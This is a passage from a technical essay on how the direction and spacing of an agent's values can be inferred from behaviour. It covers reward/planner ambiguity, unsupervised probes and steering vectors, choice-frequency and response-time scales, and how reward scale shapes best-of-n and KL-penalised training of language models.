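An assistant can also compromise without using q, by minimizing its maximum regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best available outcome. With the readings g and −g, picking A or C risks a regret of 8, while picking B risks at most 5. On any scale that the two readings share, an outcome strictly between the extremes has a lower maximum regret than either extreme. If there are several intermediate outcomes, however, the assistant must pick the one nearest the midpoint of the scale, which can't be identified from a ranking alone.

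### Where the sign is only a convention

Statisticians who use factor analysis rarely worry about signs. In *Identifiability and Inference for Generalized Latent Factor Models* (Cui and Xu, 2026), a person's answer to a questionnaire item depends on hidden traits f and on loadings λ, which describe how strongly the item reflects each trait. Only the products of loadings and traits matter, and (−λ)·(−f) = λ·f. The paper's definition of identifiability therefore allows the traits to change sign or order. Cui and Xu call this standard practice because such changes don't affect the interpretation.

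If the software returns extraversion, one of the traits in the personality example, with its sign reversed, an item about enjoying parties gets a negative loading. The analyst sees that high scores belong to people who avoid parties, and either renames the factor "introversion" or flips the signs of both the scores and the loadings. The reversal is harmless because the loadings flip with the factor and the analyst can read the questions.

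The rule an agent uses to turn a goal variable into choices plays the same role as the loadings do for a factor. Flipping the signs of both the variable and the rule leaves the agent's choices unchanged. But if an observer keeps only the variable and asks a competent optimizer to increase it, the result may be the opposite of the goal.

### Planner and reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone doesn't separate the rule from the goal. They split an agent into a reward function R (the goal) and a planner p (the rule). The planner takes a reward function and returns a policy, which specifies what the agent does in every situation, so p contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer knows the agent's policy π and looks for a pair (p, R) such that p(R) = π.

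Define the negative of a planner by (−p)(R) = p(−R), so that −p does with any reward what p would do with its opposite. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π.

If a planner p, which turns a reward into a policy, fits the behaviour when given the reward R, then so does the pair (−p, −R), where −p does the opposite of what its reward favours. For example, a chess program that wins its games might have the goal of winning and play well, or it might have the goal of losing and choose the worst move for that goal on every turn. Both descriptions predict the same moves, so watching more games doesn't help to tell them apart. Every reward also fits every policy π, since some planner ignores its reward and always returns π.

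Choosing the simpler description can't settle whether the goal is R or −R. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs the pair (p, R). Adding a short instruction that negates both parts turns a program for (p, R) into one for (−p, −R), and the same instruction converts a program for (−p, −R) back. The lengths of the two shortest programs therefore differ by at most the length of that instruction.

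Simplicity may even favour descriptions that nobody would accept. One combines a reward of zero with a planner that always returns π. Another combines a reward for whatever action the agent takes with a planner that always takes the largest immediate reward. A program can build either from π in a few steps, so both are close to the shortest possible. There is also a less formal argument that a sensible account of a human being is longer, because it must specify the person's biases in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for goods, and this bias seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

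An observer can't determine the sign from observation and simplicity alone, and also needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call a *normative assumption*. This is a belief about which rewards are likely, or about what counts as roughly rational behaviour, that the observer can't deduce from the behaviour itself. They infer that people must share such assumptions, since people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational.

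We can settle the sign by assuming only that the agent does better by its own goal than it would by acting at random. If π earns a higher expected return than random actions under R, it earns a lower one under −R, so only one of the two fits the assumption. The assumption doesn't rule out a reward function that rewards whatever the agent does. It also has to apply to the agent's behaviour as a whole. Someone who loses money at a casino every week does worse than random at getting rich, but this doesn't show that they want to be poor.

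### Objections to the argument

Program length depends on the programming language, and one could design a language in which the correct pair has the shortest code. Armstrong and Mindermann concede this and restrict their result to "reasonable" languages, those that can express a few basic operations briefly. This is a substantive assumption for the degenerate descriptions. For the sign, the language only has to express negation briefly, and it would be hard to defend a language that can't.

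Others have suggested counting running time as well as length. The reward for "whatever the agent does" looks slow to compute, because the planner has to run the whole policy once for each available action. The paper's answer is that a planner able to read the reward's source code could skip these repetitions. Counting running time would in any case do little to settle the sign, because negating a number takes almost no time.

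A more promising idea is to treat biases as the best use of limited brainpower in the environment where humans evolved, which would show which planners to expect. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that this seems extremely difficult in practice and assumes that human goals are roughly the goals of evolution. They view more favourably a 2019 conference submission that starts from a nearly rational planner and adjusts it to fit a systematically biased agent. Starting there is a normative assumption that favours p over −p, because a planner that reliably does the worst thing is very far from a nearly rational one.

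The most important objection for recovered variables is that an observer might learn the sign by looking inside the agent. An appendix to the paper describes a poker player, Alice, who holds a full house that loses only if Bob has the two missing tens. Bob has been playing with great confidence, and Alice calls. She may want the money and trust the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think his confidence means he has the tens. These two possible rewards are exact negatives of each other, but both lead her to call. An observer who could see her algorithm could tell them apart, because in one version she calls if the cards give her more than an even chance of winning, and in the other she calls if Bob's manner suggests less than an even chance.

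This works only if the quantities inside Alice mean what their names suggest, as Armstrong and Mindermann note. An identifiability theorem recovers internal variables without their names. Looking inside Alice can still help, but the observer has to work out separately which variable represents the chance of winning and whether it rises or falls as that chance increases.

### How much evidence a sign takes

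When the only possible rankings are one order and its reverse, one reliable comparison shows which one is correct. If the agent strictly prefers C to A but the recovered variable gives C the lower number, the whole scale is reversed.

Unreliable comparisons can also identify the sign if there are enough of them. Suppose each is right 60 per cent of the time, independently of the others, and the observer starts at even odds. Each comparison multiplies the odds of the sign it supports by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. If ten more comparisons support one sign than the other, the odds for that sign are about 58 to 1.

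A method for finding out what language models know shows how little one such comparison may settle. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, attach both "Yes" and "No" to a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and record the model's internal activations for each version. They then train a probe, a small function that turns activations into a probability p of being true. The training uses no correct answers. It minimizes

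[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}²,

which requires the two probabilities to add up to one and pushes the smaller of them towards zero.

Replacing p with 1 − p leaves this loss unchanged whenever the two probabilities add up to one. A probe that gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.1 to "No" has a loss of 0.01, and so does a probe that gives 0.1 and 0.9. The loss therefore doesn't show whether a high probability means "true" or "false". Burns and colleagues reported the accuracy of whichever labelling scored higher on each test set. This raises the reported accuracy only slightly, since guessing on 400 questions would score about 52 per cent on average this way. Across five models the probes averaged 71.2 per cent, against 67.2 per cent for the models' own adjusted answers.

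Burns and colleagues add that conjunctions could in principle determine the direction without labels, because "and" is not symmetric between true and false. Joining a true statement to a false one gives a false statement. A goal variable has a similar asymmetry if the agent chooses well. A position from which the agent can reach either A or C is worth as much as C, the better of the two. If the recovered variable gives that position the same number as the lower-numbered outcome, its sign is reversed. This again assumes a competent planner, so Armstrong and Mindermann's argument still applies.

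Later critics found a larger ambiguity than the sign. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that any arbitrary division of the questions into two groups corresponds to some probe with the lowest possible loss. They also show that this can happen in practice. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews, many of the trained probes perfectly separated the prompts by the added word, and accuracy on whether the review was positive fell to 50 per cent. When the prompts mentioned what a character called Alice thought of each film, the probes predicted Alice's opinion.

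The theorem proves only that such probes exist, not that training will find them. On ordinary prompts the method does find something related to truth. Burns and colleagues trained it on Amazon reviews and got an average accuracy of 71.8 per cent across other tasks. But in the experiments of Farquhar and colleagues, where the method found the variable "Banana" versus "Shed", one labelled review would decide which word to call the positive end without revealing that the variable has nothing to do with reviews. Finding the mistake would take a series of labelled cases, on which accuracy would be near one half.

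### Signs that differ between domains

One comparison is also not enough to determine the sign if the sign changes between settings. Suppose a variable records White's material advantage in chess. A program aims to raise it when playing White and to lower it when playing Black. Someone who infers from one game as White that the program always aims for high values will wrongly conclude that it is trying to lose when it plays Black.

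*Identifying Dependent Components from Multi-domain Linear Mixtures* (Xu, Parkkonen and colleagues, 2026) proves a result that leaves the sign of each hidden variable unknown. The data come from several domains, such as brain scans of different people. The hidden variables have the same joint distribution in every domain, but each domain multiplies each variable by its own factor before the same matrix mixes them into the observations. If the factors vary enough, the covariances of the observations determine the hidden variables up to order, scale and a sign that may differ between domains.

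Suppose there is one hidden variable Z. If a domain multiplies Z by d, the resulting variance is d²·Var(Z), which is the same for d and −d. An observer who relies on variances and covariances may therefore recover the variable with its sign reversed in one domain but not in the next. With T domains, there are 2ᵀ possible sign patterns for a single goal variable, and the observer needs a reliable comparison in each domain. The guarantee for five hidden variables requires 70 domains, although Xu and colleagues find that far fewer often suffice.

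Assuming that all the factors have the same sign removes the ambiguity. This is reasonable for a brain region that is more active in some people than in others. For a goal, it means assuming that the agent never wants the opposite in a different setting, which the chess program violates. Without this assumption, the data could still help if the distribution of Z has a long tail on one side, because the tail changes sides in any domain where the sign flips. Covariances don't capture this, but a method that also used skewness could align the domains, and one comparison would then be enough to settle the sign in all of them.

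Experiments on language models suggest that signs vary between inputs. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to strengthen some behaviour. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reports that these vectors strengthened the intended behaviour on average but shifted 29 to 43 per cent of samples the opposite way, depending on the type of prompt used to build the vector. A test on one randomly chosen input would therefore often show the wrong direction. On the six datasets where steering worked worst, about half the samples moved the wrong way.

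Some of these reversals may occur because the vector is a poor estimate of the right direction, rather than because the model uses a concept in opposite ways. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) supports this explanation for some behaviours. A steering vector summarizes many differences between activations with and without the behaviour. Steering was stronger and fewer samples reversed when those differences pointed in similar directions. For the behaviours that were hardest to steer, the differences were scattered or even at right angles to the vector, so there may be no single direction whose sign could be determined.

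*Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) describes a more systematic reversal in the outputs of attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. Texts that contain a concept reliably score higher along some directions there, yet adding such a direction suppresses the concept in the model's output, and subtracting it promotes the concept. The pattern appeared for several combinations of model and concept. Someone who chose the sign of such a direction by checking which texts score high would therefore suppress the concept when adding the direction to promote it.

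## What evidence can turn a ranking into a cardinal scale?

A few reliable comparisons can determine the direction of a goal variable, but no number of error-free comparisons between sure outcomes can determine its spacing. For A, B and C, the only missing number is B's break-even probability, which is also B's position on a scale from 0 at A to 1 at C. It is 0.375 under g and 0.5 under √g. Each kind of evidence relies on an assumption about how the agent turns values into behaviour to supply this number.

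| Evidence | What the observer records | What the observer assumes | What stays free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles | the odds at which a gamble is as good as a sure outcome | the agent maximizes expected utility and believes the stated odds | zero and unit |
| Differences | which of two improvements is larger | the agent compares improvements consistently | zero and unit |
| Trade-offs | which combinations of aims are equally good | the values of the aims add up | one shared unit, and a zero for each aim |
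| Choice frequencies | how often the agent picks each option | how errors depend on the gap in value | zero, and the unit if the noise level is unknown |
| Response times | how fast the agent chooses | larger gaps lead to faster choices | all but the order of the gaps, unless the exact relation is known |

### Gambles

The standard gamble measures the break-even probability directly. The observer offers the agent a choice between B and a lottery over A and C, and adjusts the probability p of C until the agent is indifferent. An agent with utility g takes the lottery at p = 0.5 and B at p = 0.25, so the observer tries values between these until reaching the break-even probability, 0.375. With more outcomes, the observer repeats the procedure for each one between the worst and the best.

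If the agent distorts probabilities, the measured scale is distorted too. Suppose an agent with utility g treats a probability p of the better outcome as if it were p². It is indifferent when p² = 0.375, so an observer who trusts the stated odds puts B at 0.612. The observer can catch this with another gamble. Let X be an outcome worth 5, which the same procedure puts at √0.5 = 0.707. If the measured scale were right, the agent would find X as good as a gamble between B and C at

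p = (0.707 − 0.612) / (1 − 0.612) ≈ 0.24.

X actually lies a fifth of the way from B to C, so the agent is indifferent at √0.2 ≈ 0.45. An agent that maximizes a quantile is easier to detect, because it gives the same p for B and X even though it prefers X to B.

### Differences and trade-offs

Instead of using gambles, an observer can ask the agent which of two improvements is larger. Under g, the step from B to C is larger than the step from A to B, so B is below 0.5 on a scale where A is 0 and C is 1. Midpoints locate B more precisely. If X is worth 5 under g, it is halfway between A and C. An outcome halfway between A and X is worth 3, and one halfway between that outcome and X is worth 4. The agent finds this last outcome exactly as good as B, so B is at 0.375. This method works only if outcomes with the right values exist. A chess program with only three results has no midpoints, so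 an observer learns only which of the two steps is larger.

People can say which improvement is larger, but it is less clear what an agent would have to *do* to show it, since agents choose outcomes and not transitions. Trade-offs between aims offer one answer. Suppose an agent adds the value of a square field to the value of some second good. The observer picks a fixed amount of the second good as a yardstick, without knowing what it is worth, and finds these matches:

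| Field plus yardstick | Equally good field without it |
|---|---|
| 1 km side | 2 km side |
| 2 km side | 2.65 km side |
| 2.65 km side | 3.16 km side |

Write u for the value of the field and v for the value of the second good. The first match means that u(1) + v(yardstick) = u(2) + v(none), so

u(2) − u(1) = v(yardstick) − v(none).

The other two enlargements are worth the same amount, so the four fields, with areas of 1, 4, 7 and 10 square km, are equally spaced in value. Suppose A, B and C are fields with sides of 1, 2 and 3 km. A and B are the first two fields, and C, with an area of 9 square km, lies between the third and the fourth. B is therefore between a third and a half of the way from A to C in value. A smaller yardstick would give a narrower range. The observer needs only the agent's preferences among sure combinations.

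In 1960, the economist Gérard Debreu worked out when preferences have this additive form. They must be continuous, and when combinations differ only in some aims, the agent's ranking of them must not depend on the levels of the other aims. These conditions are enough if at least three aims matter to the agent. The scales are then unique apart from one shared unit and a separate zero for each aim. With two aims, preferences must also meet a further condition. If (x₁, y₂) is as good as (x₂, y₁), and (x₂, y₃) is as good as (x₃, y₂), then (x₁, y₃) must be as good as (x₃, y₁). For an agent that adds values, this follows from adding the two equations and cancelling.

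An additive scale doesn't necessarily describe how an agent ranks gambles. If an agent ranks sure combinations by u + v, then √(u + v), or any other increasing function of the total, gives the same ranking. The agent's trade-offs between u and v therefore can't determine which of these functions has the expected value it uses to rank gambles.

### How often the agent chooses each option

Agents often choose differently when they face the same options again. If they make more mistakes when two options are close in value, the frequency of each choice contains information about the gap. The Bradley–Terry model assumes a logistic link between the two:

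P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(x) − u(y))), and so u(x) − u(y) = ln(P / (1 − P)).

Suppose an agent picks B over A 73 per cent of the time and C over B 88 per cent of the time. If the probability of choosing one option over another is a logistic function of the gap in their values, the gap between A and B is about 1 and the gap between B and C is about 2. In 1927, the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a slightly different link between frequencies and gaps, in which the value of each option fluctuates according to a normal distribution and people choose whichever option is higher at the moment.

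| Assumed link | Gap from A to B | Gap from B to C | Position of B | Predicted frequency of C over A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 100% |
| Normal | 0.62 | 1.18 | 0.34 | 96% |
| Logistic | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.33 | 95% |
| Cauchy (heavy-tailed) | 0.89 | 2.54 | 0.26 | 91% |

The same two frequencies put B anywhere from 0.26 to 0.38, depending on the assumed noise. The last column can be used to test that assumption, because the gap from A to C must equal the sum of the other two gaps. However, distinguishing the logistic link from the normal one would take well over a thousand repetitions of the choice between A and C.

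If the observer assumes only that larger gaps produce higher frequencies, the two frequencies show that the second step is larger, but not by how much. Debreu proved in 1958 that this assumption can still give a complete interval scale if there are enough outcomes. Equal frequencies mark equal steps, so the observer can find midpoints without knowing exactly how frequency depends on the gap. Debreu's main condition is that if a beats b no more often than c beats d, then a beats c no more often than b beats d.

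Inferring the size of the gap between two options from how reliably a person chooses one over the other requires the same link between reliability and gap size for every pair. An example from the psychologist Amos Tversky shows how that can fail. Someone torn between a trip to Paris and a trip to Rome will always prefer Paris plus one dollar to Paris alone. If the same link held for every pair, the extra dollar would be worth a great deal, and the person should nearly always choose Paris plus one dollar over Rome. In reality they would still be torn. They choose reliably between the two Paris options because the comparison is easy, not because a dollar matters much.

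If the noise can also be lopsided, choice frequencies may not even reveal which option has the higher average utility. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) gives the example of an agent choosing between 1 for certain and a 1-in-20 chance of 20. The agent's attitude to risk fluctuates, and it picks the safe option 60 per cent of the time. It never prefers the safe option by more than 0.83 units of utility, but it can prefer the gamble by as much as 2.31. The gamble's average utility is higher by about 0.05, although the agent usually rejects it. The paper also cites an earlier finding that expected utility theory seems to be contradicted by a set of choices if the noise is the same for every pair of options, but fits the same choices as well as rival theories do if the noise can vary between pairs.

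Developers can also ask for graded answers instead of collecting repeated choices. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* proposes training reward models on answers such as "slightly better", which it can count as a preference of 60 per cent. In its experiments, finer grades led to better reward models, and so did including some ties. The scale depends on the number attached to each phrase. With a logistic link, 60 per cent means a reward gap of 0.41, while 70 per cent would mean a gap of 0.85. The paper's justification is the "wisdom of the crowd", the observation that the average of many people's estimates can be very accurate. Averaging would help if annotators make random errors around the right number, but not if they share a different idea of what "slightly" means.

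### Response times

People usually choose faster when one option is clearly better. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues assume that the time an agent takes to choose is a decreasing function of the momentary gap in utility, and show that response times can then replace some assumptions about noise. They first show that x has at least as high an average utility as y if, for every time limit, the agent chooses x at least as often as y within that limit. Suppose the agent chooses x 60 per cent of the time, and makes half of its x choices and 80 per cent of its y choices within a second. Choices of x within a second then make up 30 per cent of all choices, and those of y make up 32 per cent, so the condition fails. The fast choices of y suggest that the agent strongly prefers y when it does prefer it.

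If the noise is symmetric, an observer can also use response times to tell which of two gaps is larger. Suppose the agent chooses z over x with probability p > ½, and let v be the average gap between them. The momentary gap is below 0 with probability 1 − p, so by symmetry it is above 2v with the same probability. Gaps above 2v produce the fastest choices of z, which are a share (1 − p)/p of all choices of z. The time by which the agent has made that share of its z choices is therefore r(2v), the response time for a gap of 2v. The share is about 67 per cent at p = 0.6 and 25 per cent at p = 0.8. A longer time means a smaller gap, so the observer can compare the step from A to B with the step from B to C and then look for midpoints.

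How much larger one gap is than another depends on r, the relation between the gap and the time a choice takes. If the time is one divided by the gap, choices that take one second and half a second have gaps of 1 and 2. If it is one divided by the square of the gap, the gaps are 1 and 1.41. Benkert, Liu and Netzer (2024) generalize this in *Time is Knowledge*. An analyst who knew the exact relation between value and speed could recover the entire distribution of the latent variable, but one who knew only that the relation is monotone could detect only the properties that every monotone transformation preserves.

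Intermediate assumptions can still be useful. Bond and Lang's argument about happiness surveys implies that ordinary answers can't show whether extra income adds less happiness for people who are already rich. Using response times from a survey, Benkert and colleagues clearly reject the hypothesis that it adds more happiness for them, and can't reject the hypothesis that it adds less. They also warn that people differ in their general speed, that some questions are harder, and that a quick answer may come from instinct. The trip to Paris plus one dollar is a problem here too, since the choice is so simple that people make it quickly.

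Response times are less promising for language models. A model that must answer "A" or "B" immediately does roughly the same amount of computation for any pair of options, so its response time is weak evidence of the difference in value between them.

### What comparisons reveal about rewards

An agent's rewards add up over time, so comparing whole courses of action gives some of the information that trade-offs provide. A reward function R assigns a number to each transition from one state to the next by some action. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) works out what different kinds of data reveal about R.

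They treat a data source as a function f that turns a reward function into data. Two reward functions belong together if they produce the same data, so that f(R₁) = f(R₂). This divides all reward functions into equivalence classes, a division that Skalse and colleagues call the *invariance partition* of f. Now let h be whatever the observer wants to compute from the reward. This use tolerates the ambiguity of the data if

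f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies h(R₁) = h(R₂)

for every pair of reward functions. For example, choosing the best sure outcome tolerates the ambiguity of a ranking, but choosing between gambles does not.

| Unlimited data of this kind | What they leave open about the rewards |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of short stretches of behaviour | nothing |
| Noiseless comparisons of short stretches | the unit, and in some environments every increasing change of scale that keeps zero at zero |
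| Noisy comparisons of complete courses of action | shaping that shifts all returns equally |
| Choices between lotteries over complete courses | the same shaping, and the unit |
| Noiseless comparisons of complete courses | at least the same shaping and the unit |

In every row, the evidence also does not determine the rewards for transitions that cannot occur. With complete courses, it does not determine the rewards for transitions that the agent can never reach either. The noise is logistic, as in the Bradley–Terry model, with the gap multiplied by a known factor β. If β is unknown, the comparisons determine only β·R, so the unit of R is also undetermined.

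Shaping assigns a number Φ(s) to each state s and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ to

R(s, a, s′) + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

When the agent adds up its discounted rewards, the number added on entering each state cancels the number subtracted on leaving it, leaving only −Φ(s₀), the term for the starting state. If Φ is the same for every starting state, all returns shift by the same amount. So for lotteries over complete courses, we can choose only the zero and unit of the returns, but the rewards for individual steps can change in more complicated ways.

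Noisy comparisons can reveal more than noiseless ones because the frequency of mistakes depends on the gap. An agent with utility g that never makes mistakes picks B over A and C over B every time. With logistic noise and β = 1, it picks B over A 95.3 per cent of the time and C over B 99.3 per cent of the time, which correspond to gaps of 3 and 5. For short stretches of behaviour, even the zero is known, because one of the stretches has no steps and a return of exactly zero. If the agent prefers a single transition to doing nothing with probability P, the reward for that transition is

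R = (1/β)·ln(P / (1 − P)).

Random mistakes reveal the size of the gap in value between two options only if their frequency depends on that gap. An agent that picks the worse option 10 per cent of the time, however large the gap, reveals only its ranking. Skalse and colleagues stress that the result depends on the precise form of the noise and on unlimited data. Large gaps are especially hard to measure. Under a logistic choice rule, an agent facing a gap of 10 picks the worse option about once in 22,000 trials, so an observer would have to compare outcomes that are closer together and add up the gaps.

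Noiseless comparisons can sometimes reveal the scale too, because a sum can equal a single reward. Suppose an agent can take either of two actions as often as it likes, and finds taking the second action once exactly as good as taking the first action twice. Then

R(second) = R(first) + γ·R(first) = (1 + γ)·R(first).

With γ = 0.9, the second reward is 1.9 times the first, and only the unit remains unknown. (The final equation in the paper's proof swaps the two actions, but the argument is sound.) A ranking of the single rewards would show only that the second is larger. In some other environments, comparing sums adds no information beyond such a ranking. For example, if the first step earns a positive reward and every later step earns zero, comparing stretches shows only that the first reward is positive.

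Most of the data sources that Skalse and colleagues study are sufficient to find the best behaviour in the environment the data came from. The main exception is noiseless comparisons of short stretches of behaviour, which in some environments don't determine the spacing between values needed to compare behaviours whose outcomes depend on chance.

A new environment requires more evidence, especially if the observer learned the rewards by watching behaviour. Suppose an action leads to either of two states with equal probability. Rewards of 4 and 4 have the same average as rewards of 9 and −1, so the agent behaves identically under both. If the first state's probability rises to 80%, the averages become 4 and 7. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the probabilities differ between the two environments, rewards that fit the observed behaviour can have any average in the new one.

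### A scale for language models

The largest attempt to measure the values of language models relies on choice frequencies. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They asked 18 open and 5 proprietary models which of two outcomes they preferred, presenting each pair in both orders and usually repeating each prompt ten times. They then fitted a version of Thurstone's model in which each outcome has its own average utility μ and its own variance σ²:

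P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is now the cumulative normal distribution.

Larger models were more consistent. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices more accurately for larger models, and simple probes could recover these utilities from the larger models' activations. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

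Mazeika and colleagues note that consistent preferences define a utility function only up to monotone transformations, so the spacing of their fitted utilities comes from the assumption of normal noise. Two of their tests examine this spacing. In the first, they gave models choices between lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and sure outcomes. They fitted a utility to each lottery from the models' choices and compared it with the average utility of the lottery's outcomes. The two were closer in larger models. The second test used uncertain events whose probabilities the prompt did not state, such as a Democrat winning the presidency in 2028, and found the same pattern. In this test, the gap between the two utilities had a correlation of −0.68 with the models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

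The other test used 20 small scenarios, each with two starting situations and two possible endings. Suppose one start leads to the good ending with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.2. An agent that values the starts only for where they lead should give them utilities 70% and 20% of the way from the bad ending's utility to the good ending's. The utilities of larger models came closer to this pattern. When the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making a promotion less likely, the pattern disappeared.

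These are tests of a cardinal scale because a curved change of scale would generally make the fit worse. But they show a trend towards agreement rather than exact agreement, and the newest models in the study date from late 2024.

There is also reason to doubt the details of the fitted scale, partly because the researchers choose some of the noise. A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and a parameter called temperature divides the logarithm of the odds between them. If a model picks B over A 73 per cent of the time at temperature 1, it does so 88 per cent of the time at temperature 0.5 and always at temperature 0. The researchers found that the fitted averages barely changed with temperature, with correlations above 0.99. But correlation is a weak test of spacing. On A, B and C, the readings g and √g have a correlation of 0.99, although they imply different choices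 between B and the even gamble.

The same limitation applies to their robustness checks, where correlations were high for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini across seven languages, different wordings and labels, and prompts filled with software code. High correlations are good evidence that the ranking is stable, but they don't rule out differences in curvature that would change choices between gambles.

The two orders of presentation cause a further problem. Some models tend to answer "A" (or "B") regardless of the order when they have no strong preference. Mazeika and colleagues treat this as a way of expressing indifference and average over both orders, which improves the accuracy of the fit. Averaging preserves the ranking but can distort the scale. Suppose a model's logarithmic odds are the gap in value plus a bias of 3 towards the first option:

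| True gap | Frequency when listed first | When listed second | Average | Gap inferred from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 12% | 55% | 0.20 |
| 2 | 99% | 27% | 63% | 0.54 |

The second gap is twice the first but appears 2.6 times as large. Since order effects become rare in larger models, this distortion matters most for smaller models and close comparisons.

The study's exchange rates between lives depend less on the choice of scale. Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Such a rate is found by matching two quantities with the same utility, and their utilities stay equal under any increasing change of scale. The fitted curve matters only for estimating the utility of quantities the researchers did not test. They used U(N) = a·ln N + b, which fitted GPT-4o's utilities closely.

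### Do the scales have to agree?

An agent's comparisons of improvements may fit one scale while its choices between gambles fit another. For example, it may consider the step from B to C larger than the step from A to B, as g implies, but be indifferent between B and an even chance of A or C, as √g implies. These attitudes are consistent because both scales rank the outcomes the same way. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions concern only gambles, so they don't require the agent's utility to match its judgements about improvements.

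Choice frequencies can come apart from attitudes to risk as well. Multiplying an agent's utility by ten changes none of its preferences among gambles, but with fixed logistic noise it turns a frequency of 73 per cent into almost 100. Keffert and Schweizer (2024), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, describe a subtler case, in which a more cautious agent has a weaker preference for the safer option. Let lottery Y give $0 or $100 with equal probability. Lottery X is the same, except that the $100 is replaced by an even chance of $50 or $150. Every risk-averse agent prefers Y, but by different amounts. With constant absolute risk aversion α, the sum that would have to be taken from Y to make it only as good as X is:

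| α per dollar | Amount taken from Y |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | $0.59 |
| 0.01 | $3.37 |
| 0.1 | $0.03 |

The most cautious agent cares almost only about the worst outcome, which is $0 in both lotteries. It may therefore choose between them almost at random, and an observer who measures caution by how often an agent picks Y would conclude that it is nearly risk-neutral. Keffert and Schweizer also found that estimates of people's risk aversion can depend heavily on the assumed noise. A standard model compressed the estimates into a narrow range when it used one noise level for everyone, but gave very different estimates when it used a separate level for each person.

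An observer can test whether an agent's additive scale is also its scale for gambles. Suppose each of two aims can take the value A or C, with u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 9 for both. One lottery gives (A, A) or (C, C) with equal probability, and another gives (A, C) or (C, A) with equal probability. Each aim therefore has an even chance of A or C in both lotteries. An agent that maximizes the expected total is indifferent, since both lotteries have an expected total of 10. An agent that maximizes the expected square root of the total prefers the second lottery, which is worth √10 = 3.16, to the first, which is worth ½·(√2 + √18) = 2.83. Indifference in all such cases means that a single scale, up to a positive affine change, serves for both sums and gambles. The same test works for undiscounted rewards at two time steps.

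For language models, the evidence that scales based on choice frequencies agree with choices under risk is mixed. In the lottery tests of Mazeika and colleagues, the agreement improves with model size. But the logarithmic curve that fitted GPT-4o's choices would imply strong risk aversion if the model also used it for gambles, since an even chance of 1 or 100 units would be worth the same as 10 units for certain. In the later gambles of Mikaelson and colleagues, GPT-4.1's answers fitted a utility of roughly x^0.71, which puts the same gamble at about 40 units. The two studies used different models and different goods, wellbeing in the first and tokens in the second, so they don't show that any single model has two scales. A logarithmic curve could also arise without risk aversion, if a model distinguishes 100 from 101 units less reliably than 1 from 2.

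## When does a change of scale alter what a trained model does?

Developers often train a language model on scores from a reward model. The spacing between these scores usually comes from the Bradley–Terry model's assumption about noise. If that assumption is wrong, the scores may still rank responses correctly. Whether a correct ranking is enough depends on how the developer uses the scores.

### Picking the best of n

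In best-of-n sampling, the developer generates n responses to each prompt from an unchanged language model and keeps the one with the highest score. An increasing φ doesn't change which response scores highest, so the developer keeps the same one on every scale. If the model produces A, B and C equally often, the best of four responses is A only when all four are A, which has a probability of (1/3)⁴, or 1.2 per cent. It is C when at least one of the four is C, which has a probability of 1 − (2/3)⁴, or 80.2 per cent.

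Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that if a reward model ranks every pair of responses correctly, no other scores give best-of-n a higher expected true reward, however well spaced they are.

### Training with a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. Developers usually include the KL penalty that Ziegler and colleagues used, with the model before this training as the reference model π_ref. Averaged over the trained model's responses, the objective is

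E[r] − β·E[ln(π/π_ref)].

To find the best π, let π* = π_ref·exp(r/β)/Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Then r = β·ln(π*/π_ref) + β·ln Z, and substituting this into the objective gives

β·ln Z − β·E[ln(π/π*)].

Only the second term depends on π. The average in it is the KL divergence between π and π*, which is zero if the two are the same and positive otherwise, so the best policy is π*. *GARDO* (2025), which applies the formula to image generators, writes out the consequence for two outputs x and y:

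π*(x)/π*(y) = (π_ref(x)/π_ref(y))·exp((r(x) − r(y))/β).

The differences in reward now matter. If A, B and C are equally likely at first and β = 1, the final shares are:

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, reward g | 0.03% | 0.7% | 99.3% |
| KL penalty, reward √g | 9.0% | 24.5% | 66.5% |
| KL penalty, reward ln g | 7.1% | 28.6% | 64.3% |
| Best of four, any increasing scale | 1.2% | 18.5% | 80.2% |

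Adding a constant to every reward has no effect, even if the constant differs between prompts, because it cancels when we divide by Z. Multiplying every reward by a is equivalent to dividing β by a. The unit of reward therefore matters under a KL penalty, though it never does in choices between lotteries. A developer can undo a change of unit by adjusting β, but not a change of curvature. For example, C gets 66.5 per cent both under g with β = 4.54 and under √g with β = 1, but A gets 11.4 per cent under the first and 9.0 under the second.

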